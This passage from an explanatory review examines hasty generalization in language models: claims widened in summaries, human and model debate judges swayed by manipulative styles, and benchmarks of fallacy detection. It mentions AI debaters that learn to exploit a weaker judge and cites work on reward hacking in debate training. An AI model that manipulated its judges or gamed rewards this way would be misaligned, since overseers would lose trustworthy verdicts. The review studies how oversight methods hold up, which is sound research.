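Absolute wording is another possible sign of generalizing too far, since a case that supports a claim about some schools can't support one about "absolutely every school". *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people who were paid for persuading others to choose particular quiz answers, and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than the people did. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models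 used fewer such words than human persuaders, though they also used fewer hedges such as "maybe". The studies differed in their models, topics and instructions, which may explain the disagreement. Word counts are also a crude measure, because they count "I completely understand your doubts" as absolute wording but miss generalizations such as "phone bans raise results".

### Widened claims in research summaries

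A model can also generalize too far when it summarizes someone else's evidence. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) draws on 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of GPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and some also summarized 100 full medical articles.

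Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways a summary can widen a study's claim. Suppose a study reports that results rose at 12 of the 20 schools that banned phones. A summary could drop the quantity and make a generic statement, such as "phone bans raise results". It could change the past tense to the present, so that the finding seems to hold now and at other schools. Or it could turn a description into advice, such as "schools should ban phones". The most common change was replacing a stated quantity with a generic statement, which readers tend to take as a claim about nearly all cases.

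The study used three prompts: a plain request for a summary, a request to work step by step, and a request not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained at least one of the three kinds of broad claim. Only 20% of the abstracts themselves did.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
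| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested | Not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested | Not tested |

Among the models in the table that were asked for accuracy, all except Claude 3.5 Sonnet overgeneralized more when asked. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, did help. The odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

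The human comparison used *NEJM Journal Watch* summaries of the same 100 medical articles, written by experts for doctors. These were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad claims. For the model summaries, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times those for the human ones. Odds grow faster than percentages, so this doesn't mean that five times as many summaries had one. On the medical abstracts, 89% of LLaMA 3.3's summaries contained a broad claim, against 20% of the originals. That is about four and a half times the share, but the estimated odds were 39 times as high. Expert summarizers are also a demanding standard, and university press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have done worse.

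These rates measure generalization beyond the source, not reliance on too few cases. A summary of a trial with thousands of patients can count as widened, while a faithful summary of the phone-ban argument would not, because the source already generalizes from one school. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader claims, and they acknowledge that it sometimes does.

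Some changes matter much more than others. One study found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT changed this to "does not significantly increase", which few doctors would object to. Another study found that weekly injections of dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. This summary omits the doses, the placebo and the length of the trial, and adds a claim about safety that the original conclusion didn't make.

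Widening can still lead to hasty generalization. If a model reads an accurate report about one school and writes that "phone bans raise results", it reaches the phone-ban argument's conclusion, which the report doesn't contain. Anyone who reads only the summary can't tell that the evidence came from a single school.

Peters and Chin-Yee warn that newer models tended to widen claims more, and they suggest using Claude for scientific summaries. Their figures for the medical abstracts only partly support either point. With the plain request, LLaMA's share rose from 51% to 89% between versions 2 and 3.3, but OpenAI's rose from 50% for GPT-4 Turbo to 65% for ChatGPT-4o and then fell to 41% for ChatGPT-4.5. Claude's rose from 19% for Claude 2 to 40% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to ChatGPT-4.5's. Peters and Chin-Yee count ChatGPT-4.5 but not Claude 3.7 among the models that widened claims significantly,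 although neither passes the stricter threshold (0.025) they set in their methods. They finished testing in March 2025, and developers have since released several generations of models. Because the shares changed so much in both directions between versions, these figures can't be used to estimate how often current models widen claims.

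## Whether human readers and debate judges notice

A weak generalization does little harm if readers recognize it as weak. But experiments since 1980 suggest that a vivid story can change readers' view of a whole group even when they know the case is unusual. The students who estimated how many shreebles were blue allowed for variability when researchers asked them for percentages, but readers of a vivid story usually aren't asked for any.

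### One vivid case

In the best-known demonstration, *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980), Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett gave people a vivid, unflattering account of a woman who had lived on welfare for many years. They told some readers that most recipients left welfare much sooner, and others that her case was typical. Readers came away with a lower opinion of welfare recipients in general than people who hadn't read the account, and knowing that she was atypical made little difference.

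These readers' conclusions are partly defensible. The woman was unusual in how long she had been on welfare, but the habits described in the account may still have been typical. The same team's experiment with a prison guard weakens this defence. People watched an interview with a guard who came across as either humane or brutal. Those who saw the humane guard thought better of prison guards in general than those who saw the brutal one, even when the experimenters had told them that the guard they would see was unlike most guards.

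With these warnings, the experimenters answered the critical question about typicality before anyone had to ask it, and nobody disputed them. Readers and viewers had the information they needed to discount the case but made little use of it.

### Stories against statistics

The evidence is less consistent on whether a story is more persuasive than good statistics. In *Anecdotal, Statistical, and Causal Evidence*, the communication researcher Hoeken had 324 people read a newspaper article claiming that a new cultural centre would be profitable. The article supported this claim with an anecdote, statistics or a causal explanation, and the statistics were the most convincing.

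How persuasive an anecdote is also depends on the kind of argument it supports. Bakadesuyo (2010), a blog, quotes the summary of three later experiments by Hoeken and Lettica Hustinx. When the argument was a generalization, statistics were more persuasive than an anecdote. When it was an analogy from one case to another, the two were equally persuasive if the cases were similar, but statistics were more persuasive if they were not.

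If people think about schools in the same way, they would find one school's results less convincing than figures from many schools as evidence that phone bans work in general. But they might find the one school's results as convincing as the figures if the claim were about a single, similar school nearby. If the results came from a boarding school and the claim was about a day school, the figures would again be more convincing. These reactions are sensible, and they suggest that people pay some attention to how well a case fits a claim.

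They don't contradict Hamill and colleagues, though. If one school's success should move a reader's opinion by one point but moves it by five, she has overreacted to the anecdote, even if national figures would have moved her by ten. Experiments that only compare the two kinds of evidence can't detect this overreaction, because they don't establish how much either should persuade.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, reach different conclusions partly because they group the experiments differently. In 1997 Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss found that statistics were slightly more persuasive than stories overall. In 2015 Simon Zebregs and colleagues separated the outcomes and found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (2020), Freling, Yang and colleagues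 combined 61 papers and found that the result depended on emotional engagement. Stories were more persuasive when the issue involved a severe threat, the reader's health or the reader personally, while statistics were more persuasive when the stakes were lower or fell on other people.

The difference between outcomes makes sense. Figures are direct evidence of how often phone bans work. A head teacher deciding whether to introduce one also has to imagine doing it, and a story about a school that managed it can help her with that.

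Emotional stakes are harder to interpret. A frightened reader may care less about the average outcome than about whether a disaster could happen to her, and a single case proves that it could. Her attention to the story is then reasonable, and she makes a mistake only if she treats the disaster as likely. Most studies of persuasion can't separate these two responses, because they measure how much people's opinions changed and not what they inferred.

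### The criteria people use

Peter Jan Schellens and colleagues, including Hoeken, studied people's reasons more directly in 2017. They asked laypeople to think of a strong and a weak argument for a claim, and then rank ready-made arguments from strongest to weakest. Interviewers asked them to explain their choices. The arguments followed five schemes, including argument from example.

The participants used some of the criteria in argumentation theorists' critical questions, although nobody had given them a list of those questions. They combined general standards, such as whether a reason was relevant and acceptable, with standards specific to an argument scheme, such as whether an authority had real expertise.

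But the participants knew that their task was to evaluate arguments and that they would have to explain their reasons to an interviewer. Someone reading a newspaper column has no such prompt. The simplest way to reconcile this study with the one about welfare is that people have reasonable standards but often don't apply them until prompted. To test this directly, researchers could give the same weak generalizations to two groups of readers, interview only one group, and compare how much each group's opinions changed.

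Fluent writing may also make readers less selective. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) showed 320 people GPT-4o's predictions about whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not meaningfully change their accuracy. Because the study tested explanations of predictions, not arguments from example, it is only indirect evidence about anecdotes.

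### Debates about detective stories

A judge in an AI debate has an advantage over most readers, because an opponent can point out mistakes. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether misleading styles of argument still work in debates, using four short detective stories with known solutions. In one, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a cocktail party. One model correctly accused a guest called Fiona, and another accused an innocent colonel with large pockets.

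Each debate had six turns. Both models described the events, then made their accusations, then replied to each other. They could interpret the facts of the story differently but weren't allowed to invent any. The human judges read only the debate, not the story.

For each story, Liu and colleagues wrote one plain debate and sixteen manipulated ones, for a total of 68. In each manipulated debate, one side used one of four styles. It kept returning to an early fact as its reference point (anchoring), added an extra reason to make its case longer (verbosity), described ordinary evidence in technical language (jargon), or reasoned fallaciously. The side accusing the culprit used the style in half of these debates, and the side accusing the innocent suspect used it in the other half. This let the researchers separate the influence of the style from the strength of the case.

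Four hundred people each judged one debate and could earn a small bonus by naming the culprit. Liu and colleagues excluded two who failed a question about the story and 29 who read too fast, leaving 369. On average, the manipulations moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

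The separate estimates for the four styles are much less certain:

| Style | Shift toward the manipulated side | 95% interval | Judges who reported any bias | Judges who named the right side | Judges who named the right style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain debate) | – | – | 49% | – | – |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 57% | 32% | 8% |
| Fallacy | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | 54% | 24% | 8% |
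| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | 49% | 28% | 8% |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | 61% | 35% | 21% |
| All four | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 | 55% | 30% | 11% |

None of the four effects is statistically significant by itself, and there is no evidence that they differ. Only 76 people judged debates with a fallacy. If the true effect is 7.1 points, a rough calculation suggests that an experiment would need about 360 such judges to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

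The 8.6-point figure is half the gap between two groups. When the manipulated side spoke first, 67% of judges chose the first speaker, and when it spoke second, 50% did. But 71% of the judges who read a plain debate also chose the first speaker. This would mean the manipulations helped second speakers a great deal and first speakers not at all, but only 72 people judged plain debates, so the 71% could easily be ten points too high or too low.

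### How much hasty generalization was there?

Hasty generalization was one of seven fallacies in the experiment, which also included straw men, false dilemmas and *post hoc* reasoning. The inventory of debates labels sixteen debates "Fallacy Oversight" without naming the fallacy in each one, and the results don't report the seven fallacies separately. If each fallacy appeared about equally often, hasty generalization would account for two or three debates and about eleven judges, which is far too few to estimate its effect.

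The instructions for this fallacy also describe something narrower than the phone-ban argument, which generalizes from one school to others. In the courtroom example that Liu and colleagues gave the models, a defendant once lost his temper with a coworker, and the speaker concludes that this outburst "tells you exactly who he is". The speaker generalizes from one incident to the defendant's character, then uses that supposed character to explain the crime. A judge might be good at spotting one of these mistakes and poor at spotting the other.

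The selection of debates probably made the manipulations look more effective than they would normally be. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges toward the manipulated side and moved none the other way. Otherwise they generated it again. Both sides also had to score at least 27 out of 30 on a rubric for good debating, which may have removed the crudest fallacies. Liu and colleagues instructed the models to reason badly, so the experiment doesn't measure how often debaters would do this unprompted.

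It matters even more for safeguards that the opponent never replied to the fallacy itself. When Liu and colleagues manipulated one side's speeches, they left the other side's as they were in the plain debate. In a real debate, the opponent could have objected that one angry outburst doesn't make someone violent. The experiment shows how judges respond to misleading arguments when an opponent defends the other answer, but not when an opponent points out the fallacy.

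### What the judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about whether either side had argued in a biased way. Among those who had read a debate with a fallacy, 54% reported some bias, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain debate, so most of these reports can't be a response to the fallacy. Across all the manipulated debates, 30% of judges correctly named the manipulated side and 11% also named the style.

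The 11% understates what people could recognize. Judges had to choose from a list that described a fallacy as "Uses one selected reasoning shortcut as a recurring reasoning pattern." Someone who noticed a sweeping conclusion drawn from one incident might not have realized that this description matched it.

Judges who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them. Rejecting a side may also have made judges more inclined to call it biased, since they identified the manipulative side after giving their verdicts. Both explanations probably contribute, and the experiment can't separate them.

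Noticing the manipulation didn't make judges more accurate, either. Those who identified the manipulated side named the culprit 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the rest. We would expect this if they simply trusted that side less instead of weighing the other evidence, because the manipulated side was right in half of the debates.

Judges who said they were familiar with the style of bias in their debate followed it as often as those who weren't. The most confident judges were right less than half the time.

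Two hundred and forty-two judges gave explanations that the researchers could analyse. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But relying on physical evidence helps only when it points to the culprit. Much of this gap comes from the necklace story, where Fiona's pointed heels had left marks in the bedroom carpet. There, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with only 4 of the other 16. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

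Liu and colleagues also report that judges did better when the model accusing the culprit spoke first (63% right) than when it spoke second (41%). They attribute the difference to speaking order, but the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder. The main result doesn't have this problem, because each side was manipulated equally often in every story. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports the opposite, a significant bias in favour of the second debater when the two take turns.

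### How the model judges voted

The six model judges that screened the debates read the same text as people did. For the sixteen debates with fallacies, they gave 96 verdicts. In 48 of these, the model had chosen the other side in the plain version, so the fallacy could have won it over. It did so 23 times. Each model had eight such verdicts:

| Model judge | Verdicts that moved to the fallacious side, out of 8 |
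|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 |

These counts exaggerate how easily fallacies sway models, because the screening guaranteed at least one changed verdict per debate, which accounts for 16 of the 23 changes. It also ruled out changes in the other direction. The comparison between models is more informative, since all six read the same debates. GPT-5.4 changed its verdict more often than GPT-4.1 Mini, a much weaker model. Eight verdicts per model are too few to rank the models reliably, but these results give no sign that a more capable model is always harder to mislead.

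Eleven of the 23 changes led a model away from the culprit and twelve led it toward the culprit, so the models' accuracy barely changed. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy might have concluded that the fallacies had no effect.

### When debate helps

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed AI debate in 2018, assumed that lies are harder to defend than to refute. If so, an opponent should usually be able to expose an unrepresentative example.

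The best results come from debates in which the debaters can see evidence that the judge can't. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge saw only their arguments.

| Judges | No help | One model arguing for one answer | Debate |
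|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% right | 78% right | 88% right |
| Models | 48% right | 54% right | 76% right |

The single model argued for the wrong answer half of the time, and making it more persuasive made judges less accurate. In debates, as supporters of debate hope, more persuasive models made judges more accurate, because the side with the right answer gained more from the extra skill.

A tool that checked quotations may be part of the explanation. It marked a debater's quotation from the story as verified if it matched the text exactly, and Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotations. This settles the first critical question, whether the premise is true, but a verified quotation can still be unrepresentative. A debater could quote the one scene in which a kind character is cruel and conclude that he is cruel. The tool would verify the quotation, and the opponent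 would have to quote the scenes in which he is kind.

Both debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment had the whole story, so they could always look for such scenes. But a debater who hears about one school with a phone ban may not have results from other schools that banned phones. If nobody in the debate has them, the judge will hear that the school might be atypical but won't find out whether it is.

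Debate has done less well when the debaters have no special access to the evidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that, under this condition, judges who hear a debate do not consistently do better than judges who answer the question on their own. The paper's own experiments, with 507 people in total, covered scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief, for example that such aircraft had never existed.

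People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after they questioned a single model that argued for one answer. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended less than eight points above it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) describes a similar advantage on disputed factual claims. Debate outperformed a single adviser by 10.0 points on claims about COVID-19 and by 3.8 points on claims about the climate, with smaller gains for people who began as sceptics.

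By comparison, judges in the detective experiment named the culprit only about 52% of the time, and did no better in the plain debates. Their debaters followed fixed plans, could not verify quotations, and argued over a suspect whom the researchers had picked because many readers of the original story had suspected him. Those differences may explain why debate helped so little there. They also show how much the results of "debate" experiments depend on their design.

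### Whether the judge gives the rebuttal its weight

An opponent's objection is useful only if the judge acts on it. Suppose a debater exposes 90% of the atypical examples its opponent uses, and the judge properly discounts half of the exposed ones. Then only 45% of the atypical examples lose their influence (0.9 × 0.5). Exposing all of them would raise this only to 50%, so beyond some point it is better to improve the judge than the debaters.

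Hamill and colleagues clearly warned people that a case was atypical, and the warning had little effect, so debate judges may also be swayed by an atypical example even after an opponent points out that it is atypical. But an opponent can also repeat the objection, explain why it matters and describe other cases. Researchers could easily test whether that is enough by giving judges debates that contain one atypical example and varying only the opponent's reply. The opponent could raise no objection, say only that the case is unusual, or give figures for all the comparable cases.

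Such a test should also include false objections. A debater can call a good example atypical, and a judge who discounts every challenged example will be wrong about the good ones. Judges could plausibly make this mistake, since nearly half of those in the detective experiment reported bias in debates that nobody had manipulated.

A judge's confidence doesn't reliably show whether she has weighed the arguments well. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, 61% of people's judgments after a debate were right, compared with 74% of those made with at least 75 out of 100 confidence. Khan and colleagues also found that debate made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. But the most confident judges of the detective debates did no better than the rest, so developers can't assume that confident verdicts will be reliable in a new kind of debate.

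Using several judges may help. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussing the debate added nothing to what people had gained from reading it. Discussion among models could do harm. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. A judge that notices an example is atypical may therefore be more likely to persuade judges that missed it if the panel includes different models.

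Carro and colleagues found mixed results for single model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant. These results matter because developers who train models through debate mostly have to use model judges.

Some evidence from training is encouraging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticizes it, the first replies and a model judge decides. Carro and colleagues report that this led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on a model's feedback. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted. They also describe an experiment in which training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

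## Whether model judges notice

Developers who train or check models at scale rely mostly on model judges, so it matters whether those judges treat a weak generalization as weak. A researcher could use the phone-ban argument to test three abilities. She could ask a model which fallacy the argument commits (naming), use the argument to try to change the model's own answer to a question (resisting), or put it in an essay and see whether the model's mark out of ten drops (grading).

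A model can be good at naming fallacies, resisting bad arguments or grading them, and still be bad at one of the others. Asking a model to name a fallacy tells it that there is one to find, whereas a grader has to notice the problem unprompted while also assessing style, structure and accuracy. A model that already has the right answer can resist a bad argument without identifying the flaw. A grader may also notice the flaw but give it less weight than the lively writing. Researchers have mostly tested whether models can name fallacies, although training on a judge's verdicts depends on how well the judge grades.

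### Naming the fallacy

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 46 tasks involving arguments. In one task, the model reads a short text and picks its fallacy from 13 labels, including "faulty generalization". The texts come from LOGIC, a dataset other researchers collected from student quiz websites. In one text, a meteorologist is called obviously unreliable for predicting the wrong amount of rain for May. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B first considered whether this was a personal attack, then correctly chose faulty generalization, reasoning that one wrong forecast doesn't make a forecaster always wrong.

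Models did much worse on the task as a whole. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for each label. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among 13 labels would score about 0.08.

| Model | Instructions only | With four solved examples | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-22B | 0.283 | 0.368 | 0.328 |
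| Qwen3-32B | 0.402 | 0.427 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.483 | 0.514 | 0.300 |

Ajjour and colleagues don't report a separate score for faulty generalization, so the models could be much better or worse at naming it than these averages suggest.

In the last column, the two better models do worse at recognizing fallacies when they reason, probably because of a length limit. On tasks like this one, the models had only 300 tokens for their reasoning and answer together. Across all the argument-reasoning tasks, Qwen3-32B failed to finish 78% of the time, and Ajjour and colleagues assigned a random label in those cases. In one case it had already considered the correct label, appeal to emotion, but kept weighing others until it ran out of tokens. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well models recognize fallacies when they can reason for as long as they need.

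An older study does have figures for hasty generalization. Lim gave GPT-4 165 texts labeled as hasty generalizations, along with texts labeled as other fallacies, and allowed it to answer "None". It answered "None" for 27 of the 165 (16%). When it did choose a fallacy, it was right between 84% and 94% of the time, depending on the type, so it correctly named somewhere between 70% and 79% of the hasty generalizations. Every text was supposed to contain a fallacy, so the test couldn't measure how often GPT-4 would find one in a sound argument.

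Models seem to overuse the label "hasty generalization". Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?*, found that GPT-4 applied it to many other fallacies. They traced this partly to GPT-4's definition of the term, which begins "A conclusion based on insufficient or biased evidence". That also fits an appeal to popularity, a false analogy and a *post hoc* argument, since all offer too little evidence. In *Follow My Lead* (2025), hasty generalization was among the three most common wrong labels for two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anyone using such a model to count hasty generalizations in essays would have to correct for false positives.

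Misnaming a *post hoc* argument may do little harm in grading, because the argument deserves a lower mark whatever the judge calls it. The name matters more when a writer has to act on the criticism, because fixing a *post hoc* argument takes different evidence from fixing the mistake the judge named.

### Doubtful labels

Some of the labels that models have to match are doubtful. Lim's instructions to GPT-4 included three examples of hasty generalization from LOGIC, and none of them clearly generalizes from one or a few cases.

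The first is the claim that a toothpaste must be great because four out of five dentists recommend it. If "four out of five" describes a survey of thousands of dentists, the sample isn't small, and the weakness may instead be that the dentists were paid or that "great" is a stronger claim than "recommended". The claim would be a hasty generalization if the company had asked only five dentists, but nothing in the text indicates that.

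In the second, the speaker is surprised that nobody in a family surfs, because the family used to live in California. The speaker makes the opposite mistake, applying a generalization about Californians to one family and overlooking exceptions.

The third is just "All chess players are geniuses." This is a false claim with no premise, so it isn't an argument. The speaker may have met one brilliant player or be repeating something she read. A model that learns from this example could reasonably conclude that any sweeping statement is a hasty generalization, including true ones such as "all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C". Neither Lim nor Pan and colleagues report how often models make this mistake.

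Doubtful labels limit how well an accurate model can score. If 10% of the labels in a test are wrong, a model that identifies every fallacy correctly will score only 90%. Doubtful labels also favor models that have learned how a particular dataset is labeled. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 0.50 on LOGIC, while a far smaller model trained on other examples from the dataset scored 0.65. The small model may have become better at recognizing fallacies, but it may also have learned what quiz writers tend to call a hasty generalization. That would explain why models of its type did badly on datasets they hadn't trained on.

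A better test of naming hasty generalizations would include sound arguments that resemble them, such as an inference from one pure sample of an element, or a single counterexample to a claim about all cases. A judge that flags these is reacting to the number of cases and ignoring how well they support the conclusion.

### Resisting the fallacy

LoFa, the benchmark in *Truth or Sophistry?*, tests whether a fallacious argument can make a model give up a correct answer. Each of its 1,952 questions has one checkable answer and is paired with a specific wrong answer. For example, the most abundant element in the Earth's crust is oxygen, and the paired wrong answer is silicon.

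To build the attacks, a program collected real facts from Wikipedia, and a model playing a pseudoscientist invented facts that favoured the wrong answer. Other models used both to write ten arguments for each wrong answer, each with a different fallacy. A checking model sent back any argument that didn't commit the intended fallacy. It agreed with a panel of five people on more than 95% of a sample of its verdicts.

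The test then has three steps:

1. The tester asks the question and continues only if the model answers correctly.
2. The tester states the false claim without any argument, for example that silicon is the most abundant element. If the model accepts it, the test ends.
3. The tester presents a fallacious argument for the claim and asks the question again. This happens up to three times, and stops early if the model switches to the wrong answer.

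The first step removes questions that the model couldn't answer. The second removes those on which a bare assertion would change its answer, so that a later change is more likely to result from the argument. The resistance score is the share of the remaining questions on which the model has not given a wrong answer after the third attack.

The test's description and its formula define resistance differently. By the description, a model resists only if it still gives the right answer. The formula also counts answers that express uncertainty. If a model stayed right on 60 questions out of 100, became unsure on 20 and gave the wrong answer on 20, it would score 80% by the formula but 60% by the description. The table shows the scores for hasty generalization on the four sets of questions.

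| Model | Natural Questions, set 1 | Natural Questions, set 2 | BoolQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 80% | 65% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63% | 92% | 72% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 72% | 93% | 84% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 91% | 68% | 82% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 95% | 91% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 96% | 89% | 96% |

The models differ most on the first set. If each of the three attacks had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 24% against Llama-3.1-8B, 8% against GPT-4 and 1.5% against DeepSeek-V3. All of these models are old. The GPT models were tested between May and July 2025, when GPT-4 was already two years old.

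Hasty generalization was one of the less effective fallacies. On the first set, GPT-4 resisted it 79% of the time, but resisted appeals to authority only 39% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B was weakest against equivocation (switching between two senses of a word), which it resisted only 15% of the time. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points, but slightly lowered it for appeals to authority.

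It is hard to tell how much of this has to do with generalizing. One of the published arguments for silicon is that sand is mostly silicon dioxide, so silicon must be the dominant element in the crust. Sand is a poor sample of the crust, but the argument fails even for sand, because silicon dioxide is slightly more than half oxygen by weight. A model could reject the argument on chemical grounds without assessing whether sand is typical.

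The invented facts are a bigger problem. Suppose an argument cites a made-up survey in which geologists found more silicon than oxygen at hundreds of sites. A model that changes its answer has trusted a false report, but it hasn't generalized from too few cases. The second step controls for the bare claim but not for the invented evidence. To isolate the fallacy, the tester would need another version of each attack that presents the same invented facts without the faulty inference. The difference between the two scores would be due to the fallacy.

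LoFa also can't distinguish good judgment from stubbornness, because a model that never changed its answer would score 100%. A fair test would include questions the model got wrong at first, followed by sound arguments for the right answer. A good judge would accept most of the sound arguments and reject the fallacious ones. Each model also faces only the questions it passed in the first two steps, so the scores in the table aren't all based on the same questions.

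Even a perfect score would be little evidence of how a model handles the phone-ban argument. A model that knows the crust is mostly oxygen can reject any argument for silicon because the conclusion is false. There is no settled answer about phone bans, so the model has to assess the argument itself. The model judges in the detective debates had to assess the arguments too, but their verdicts also don't give a fair estimate of how often judges notice the flaw, because of how Liu and colleagues selected the debates.

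### Marking it down

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual test of whether model judges overlook fallacies. Its method measures twelve biases by changing one thing in what the judge reads and checking whether the verdict changes. One is fallacy oversight, in which the judge looks at the final answer and ignores bad reasoning. In the paper's illustration, two answers correctly state that 3.8 is greater than 3.11. One explains that 0.8 is greater than 0.11, while the other claims that 3.8 is larger because it has fewer digits. A judge that checks only the conclusion would have no reason to prefer either answer.

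Tests for most biases change an answer in a way that should not affect which answer a good judge prefers, such as making it longer without improving it. The test for fallacy oversight instead breaks the reasoning in an answer, which should change the verdict. An unchanged verdict suggests that the judge missed the flaw.

Judges also change their verdicts at random, which complicates the count. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) provides a correction. Let *b* be the share of flaws that the judge overlooks and *r* the chance that its verdict flips for no reason. The verdict stays the same if the judge overlooks the flaw and no random flip occurs, or if it notices the flaw and a random flip cancels its reaction:

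share of unchanged verdicts = *b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)*r*

Suppose a judge misses 20% of flaws (*b*) and flips its verdict at random 10% of the time (*r*). Its verdict will stay the same in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of cases, so counting unchanged verdicts would overstate how often it misses flaws. The correction subtracts *r*, which leaves 16%. This is slightly too low because it equals *b*(1 − 2*r*) rather than *b*, but the difference is small when the judge rarely flips at random.

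With this correction, the rates of overlooked flaws for eight judges range from 1% to 12%. That is reassuring for mathematics and science, the subjects of the 500 questions in Ye and colleagues' test. A judge can find the flaw in "fewer digits means a larger number" by checking that step. But checking each sentence isn't enough for the phone-ban argument, because it may be true both that the school banned phones and that its results rose. The judge has to notice that information about other schools is missing.

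A judge may also notice a problem and then ignore it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested model judges on factual claims, each with a set of evidence. The judges could answer that the evidence was conflicting, but when it was, they often chose one side instead. In one version, each judge had to list the evidence for and against the claim, then give its verdict with the list in view. In most cases where a judge wrongly chose a side, its own list included evidence for the other side. The share was lower for two open-weight models (models anyone can download), at 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37.

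The same thing could easily happen with examples. A judge might write that an essay relies on a single school and still give it nine out of ten. Developers therefore have to check both that a judge can identify hasty generalizations and that it gives lower marks when it does. Separate judges for separate faults may help, as they did with toy cases in mathematical proofs, because a judge that looks for only one fault can't let good writing outweigh it.

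Judging overall quality seems harder for models than identifying particular features of an argument. Ajjour and colleagues call it the most challenging of the skills they tested, and larger models were only slightly better at it than small ones. When Mistral-22B was asked whether the first argument in a pair was better or worse than the second, it answered "better" in 89% of 3,000 cases. If the first argument was better in half of the cases, Mistral-22B could have been right in at most 61% of them (50% + 11%). Llama-3.3-70B answered "better" 49% of the time with only instructions, but 76% of the time after it saw a few solved examples.

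These results aren't direct evidence that model judges miss hasty generalizations. The correct answers in such datasets come from people's ratings, and people disagree about what makes an argument good. If the raters liked vivid stories, a model judge would be scored as wrong for marking those stories down.

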